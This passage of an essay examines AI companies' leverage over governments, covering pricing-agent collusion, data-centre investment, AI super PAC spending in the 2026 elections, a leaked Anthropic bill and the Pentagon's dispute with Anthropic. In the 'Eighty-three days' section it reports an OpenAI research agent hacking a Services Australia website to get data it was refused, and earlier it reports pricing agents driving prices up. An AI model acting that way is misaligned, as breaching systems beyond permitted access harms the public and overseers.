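A less noticeable part of the law may have a greater effect. A complaint used to need facts suggesting that the sellers had not simply acted independently. According to the California Legislature's analysis, it now needs only facts that make an agreement plausible. More plaintiffs should therefore get far enough to demand a company's instructions to its software and the records of what the software did.

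The problem will still be hard to notice. Railway regulation owed a lot to businesses that lost money to favoured competitors, but landlords who don't use the rent-setting software also benefit when neighbouring landlords charge more. Only the tenants lose, and each of them sees only their own rent.

Banning instructions to collude would also not be enough, because prices in the experiment were highest when the agent was told only to care about profit. Regulators could instead require a company to test its pricing agent in simulated markets and keep the results. Daniel Glad, a senior official at the US Justice Department, has already warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

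### Money to spend and money to withhold

Closing the gap in competition law would take new legislation, and AI companies have several ways to influence legislators. They have money, they understand their technology better than most officials do, and they control information about what it has done. Governments also increasingly depend on the companies' products.

The largest sums are investments. Stanciuc's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (2026) reports Bloomberg's count of future spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Alphabet alone has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026) breaks the total into $1.3 trillion in lease payments, some spread over 30 years, and $1.9 trillion in other purchases. Not all of this is for AI. Meta's total includes consumer gadgets, for example, and Alphabet's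 includes content licences.

A company that hasn't yet chosen a site for a data centre can press a state governor for tax breaks or lighter rules, because it can build elsewhere. Once it has signed a 30-year lease, it loses much of that leverage because it can't move the building. The economist Raymond Vernon called this reversal the *obsolescing bargain*, and it helps to explain why so many governments nationalised oil wells after foreign companies had drilled them. AI companies keep more leverage than the oil companies did, because chips go out of date within a few years. If a government demanded too much, the company might not replace them, leaving the building empty.

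A government may also hold back from regulating without anyone asking it to. The same five companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026. Worries about that spending helped cut $1 trillion from the value of an index of American technology shares in October, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A minister whose voters' pensions depend on those shares has a reason to avoid anything that might frighten investors.

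But residents have leverage too, because a data centre needs land, power and permission. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026.

### The elections of November 2026

The AI industry also tried to influence who sits in Congress, mainly through *super PACs*, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state rules. Its rival, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards.

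AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. More than a quarter of that went to one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's RAISE Act on AI safety, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After that the industry grew more cautious. Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that, as of a week before the election, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the largest bet on such a race, committees linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in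 October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

These results are good evidence that the money can't simply buy elections, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. Democrats won control of Congress, so many Republicans would have lost whoever paid for their advertisements. Outside groups spent $3.69 billion on House and Senate races, according to Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026), and the AI committees accounted for only about 2% of that.

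The cryptocurrency industry used similar tactics and spent more. In 2024 its main committee, Fairshake, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him out of the Senate, but he won. Fairshake could still advertise a success rate of about 92%, but White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favourites and 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

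White thinks much of these committees' influence comes from legislators' fear of them. If so, counting election victories misses much of what the money buys. A state legislator who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and election results wouldn't show this. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how many AI bills legislators introduce before and after a committee threatens to spend against them.

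The split between the two networks gives voters some protection, because each has a reason to expose the other. But AI companies or their investors fund much of both, and groups outside the two networks have far less to spend. One of these groups, the Guardrails Alliance, describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it spent $612,000 against a Republican in North Carolina whom Leading the Future had supported. That is a substantial sum for one House seat, but less than a tenth of what Leading the Future spent against Bores.

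### A bill from the company it would regulate

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not require the people who evaluate AI models to have a licence. It would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

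Few congressional offices have anyone who could write such a law from scratch, so a finished draft is valuable. It also settles questions that a busy legislator might never think to ask, such as whether a company must prove its model is safe or the government must prove it is dangerous. Suppose a company's own tests suggest that a new model might help someone make a biological weapon. If the company has the burden of proof, it must explain the tests or hold the model back. If the government has to prove danger in court, it needs test results that the company holds. A legislator could support either version and sincerely say that she had voted to let the government stop dangerous AI.

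Companies wrote drafts of their own regulations long before AI, and the utilities campaigned for state commissions for similar reasons. Anthropic's proposal may contain good ideas, since the people who build these models know which tests are useful. The main problem was that the bill circulated confidentially. After Politico published it, other experts could point out its weaknesses, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough." Outside experts are supposed to provide this kind of check, which depends on a reporter obtaining the draft and on critics who understand it and don't need the company's money.

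### Eighty-three days

Early on 19 June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian government body, it hacked into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

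Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened after the breach, using emails and text messages that the government later released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tips from the public. Nobody there noticed the email until the next afternoon. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

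OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). He also raised the case in a speech at the United Nations. By then, the breach had potentially compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

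The case shows how a company could gain leverage over the government, though there is no sign that OpenAI used its silence to bargain for anything. The government learned about the failure from the company responsible, at a time the company chose, and had to start with the company's account of the damage. A less scrupulous firm could have waited until after a vote on a bill, or never written. Officials were aware of this weakness and worried in their messages that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

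Different parts of the delay need different remedies. A law requiring companies to report such incidents within, say, three days of discovery could have removed most of the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record and its email. It would not have shortened the preceding 54 days, when OpenAI may not have known about the incident. Shortening that period would require companies to monitor their agents as they run and government agencies to get better at detecting intruders. The Australian government was itself responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

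Australia's institutions have begun to respond. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. The emails became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The remaining kind of leverage comes from supplying what a government can't do without, and its strength depends on the government's alternatives. Suppose an AI system saves a ministry 100 units a year compared with using its own staff, and a competitor's system would save 90. If the supplier threatens to leave unless the ministry accepts a condition, the ministry would lose only 10 by refusing. If every supplier insists on the same condition, it would lose the full 100. If the ministry has also dismissed the staff who used to do the work, it might lose 300, because the work would stop.

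The American military has used its own leverage against an AI company. Anthropic wanted the government to promise not to use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a *supply-chain risk*, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security. The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because in July 2025 it had also given Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

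Anthropic went to court, with mixed results. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

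A government department punished Anthropic even though it used the company's models, which are among the best in the world. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI companies already control governments. The state can act quickly against a company, and in ways unrelated to election spending.

Courts seriously considered Anthropic's case against the military, and the California ruling shows that a government can't always punish a company for what it says. But a judge who reviews a designation decides whether it is lawful, not whether the army should have autonomous weapons, and judges often defer more to the government when it invokes national security. Going to court is also easier for a company that can pay for two major lawsuits than for someone a surveillance system has wrongly flagged.

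The government's power over Anthropic is also different from the public's power over the government. A military that relies on software has fewer people who can refuse an order, as the Soviet officers did in 1991. A supplier's conditions on how its software is used could partly replace that check, but the Pentagon has shown that it will penalise a supplier for trying to impose them. Yet it would be odd to leave these limits to Anthropic, which nobody elected and whose next chief executive might drop the conditions or impose worse ones. Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought.

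### When leverage would differ in kind

So far AI companies' methods look familiar, and some of the sums look modest by historical standards. Electric utilities spent $25 million on publicity and advertising in 1927. That is well over $400 million in today's money, about five times what AI super PACs spent on the 2026 elections.

Governments have also depended heavily on a single supplier before. In 1981 the US Defense Department wanted the government to drop its competition case against the telephone company AT&T, because the armed forces relied on AT&T's network. This dependence gave AT&T a powerful ally inside the government, but the Justice Department continued the case, and AT&T broke up in 1984.

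AT&T carried officials' calls but didn't advise them on what to say. An AI company can supply the system that officials use to summarise the evidence against the company, compare its safety record with its rivals' and draft the law that will govern it. The company can also change that system in every office at once after selling it. The system could favour the company without anyone planning it. Fish and colleagues changed prices substantially by altering a few lines of instructions, and a slight bias across thousands of summaries might be as hard to detect as the cause of those prices.

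Governments can check whether AI companies have gained leverage over them. An agency could give the same question about AI regulation to models from several companies and to experts working without AI, then compare the answers. It could also stop using its main supplier's AI for a week and record which work can't continue. Legislators could ask ministers to report any penalty they dropped because they couldn't manage without the company.

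If AI companies had a different kind of leverage over regulators than earlier industries did, it would show in whether regulators could still build cases without their help. The Justice Department could sue AT&T because its lawyers didn't need AT&T to understand their own case. If a future competition authority could no longer build a case against an AI company without using AI from that company, or from another with the same interests, it would depend on the industry in a way that regulators of railways and telephone companies never did.
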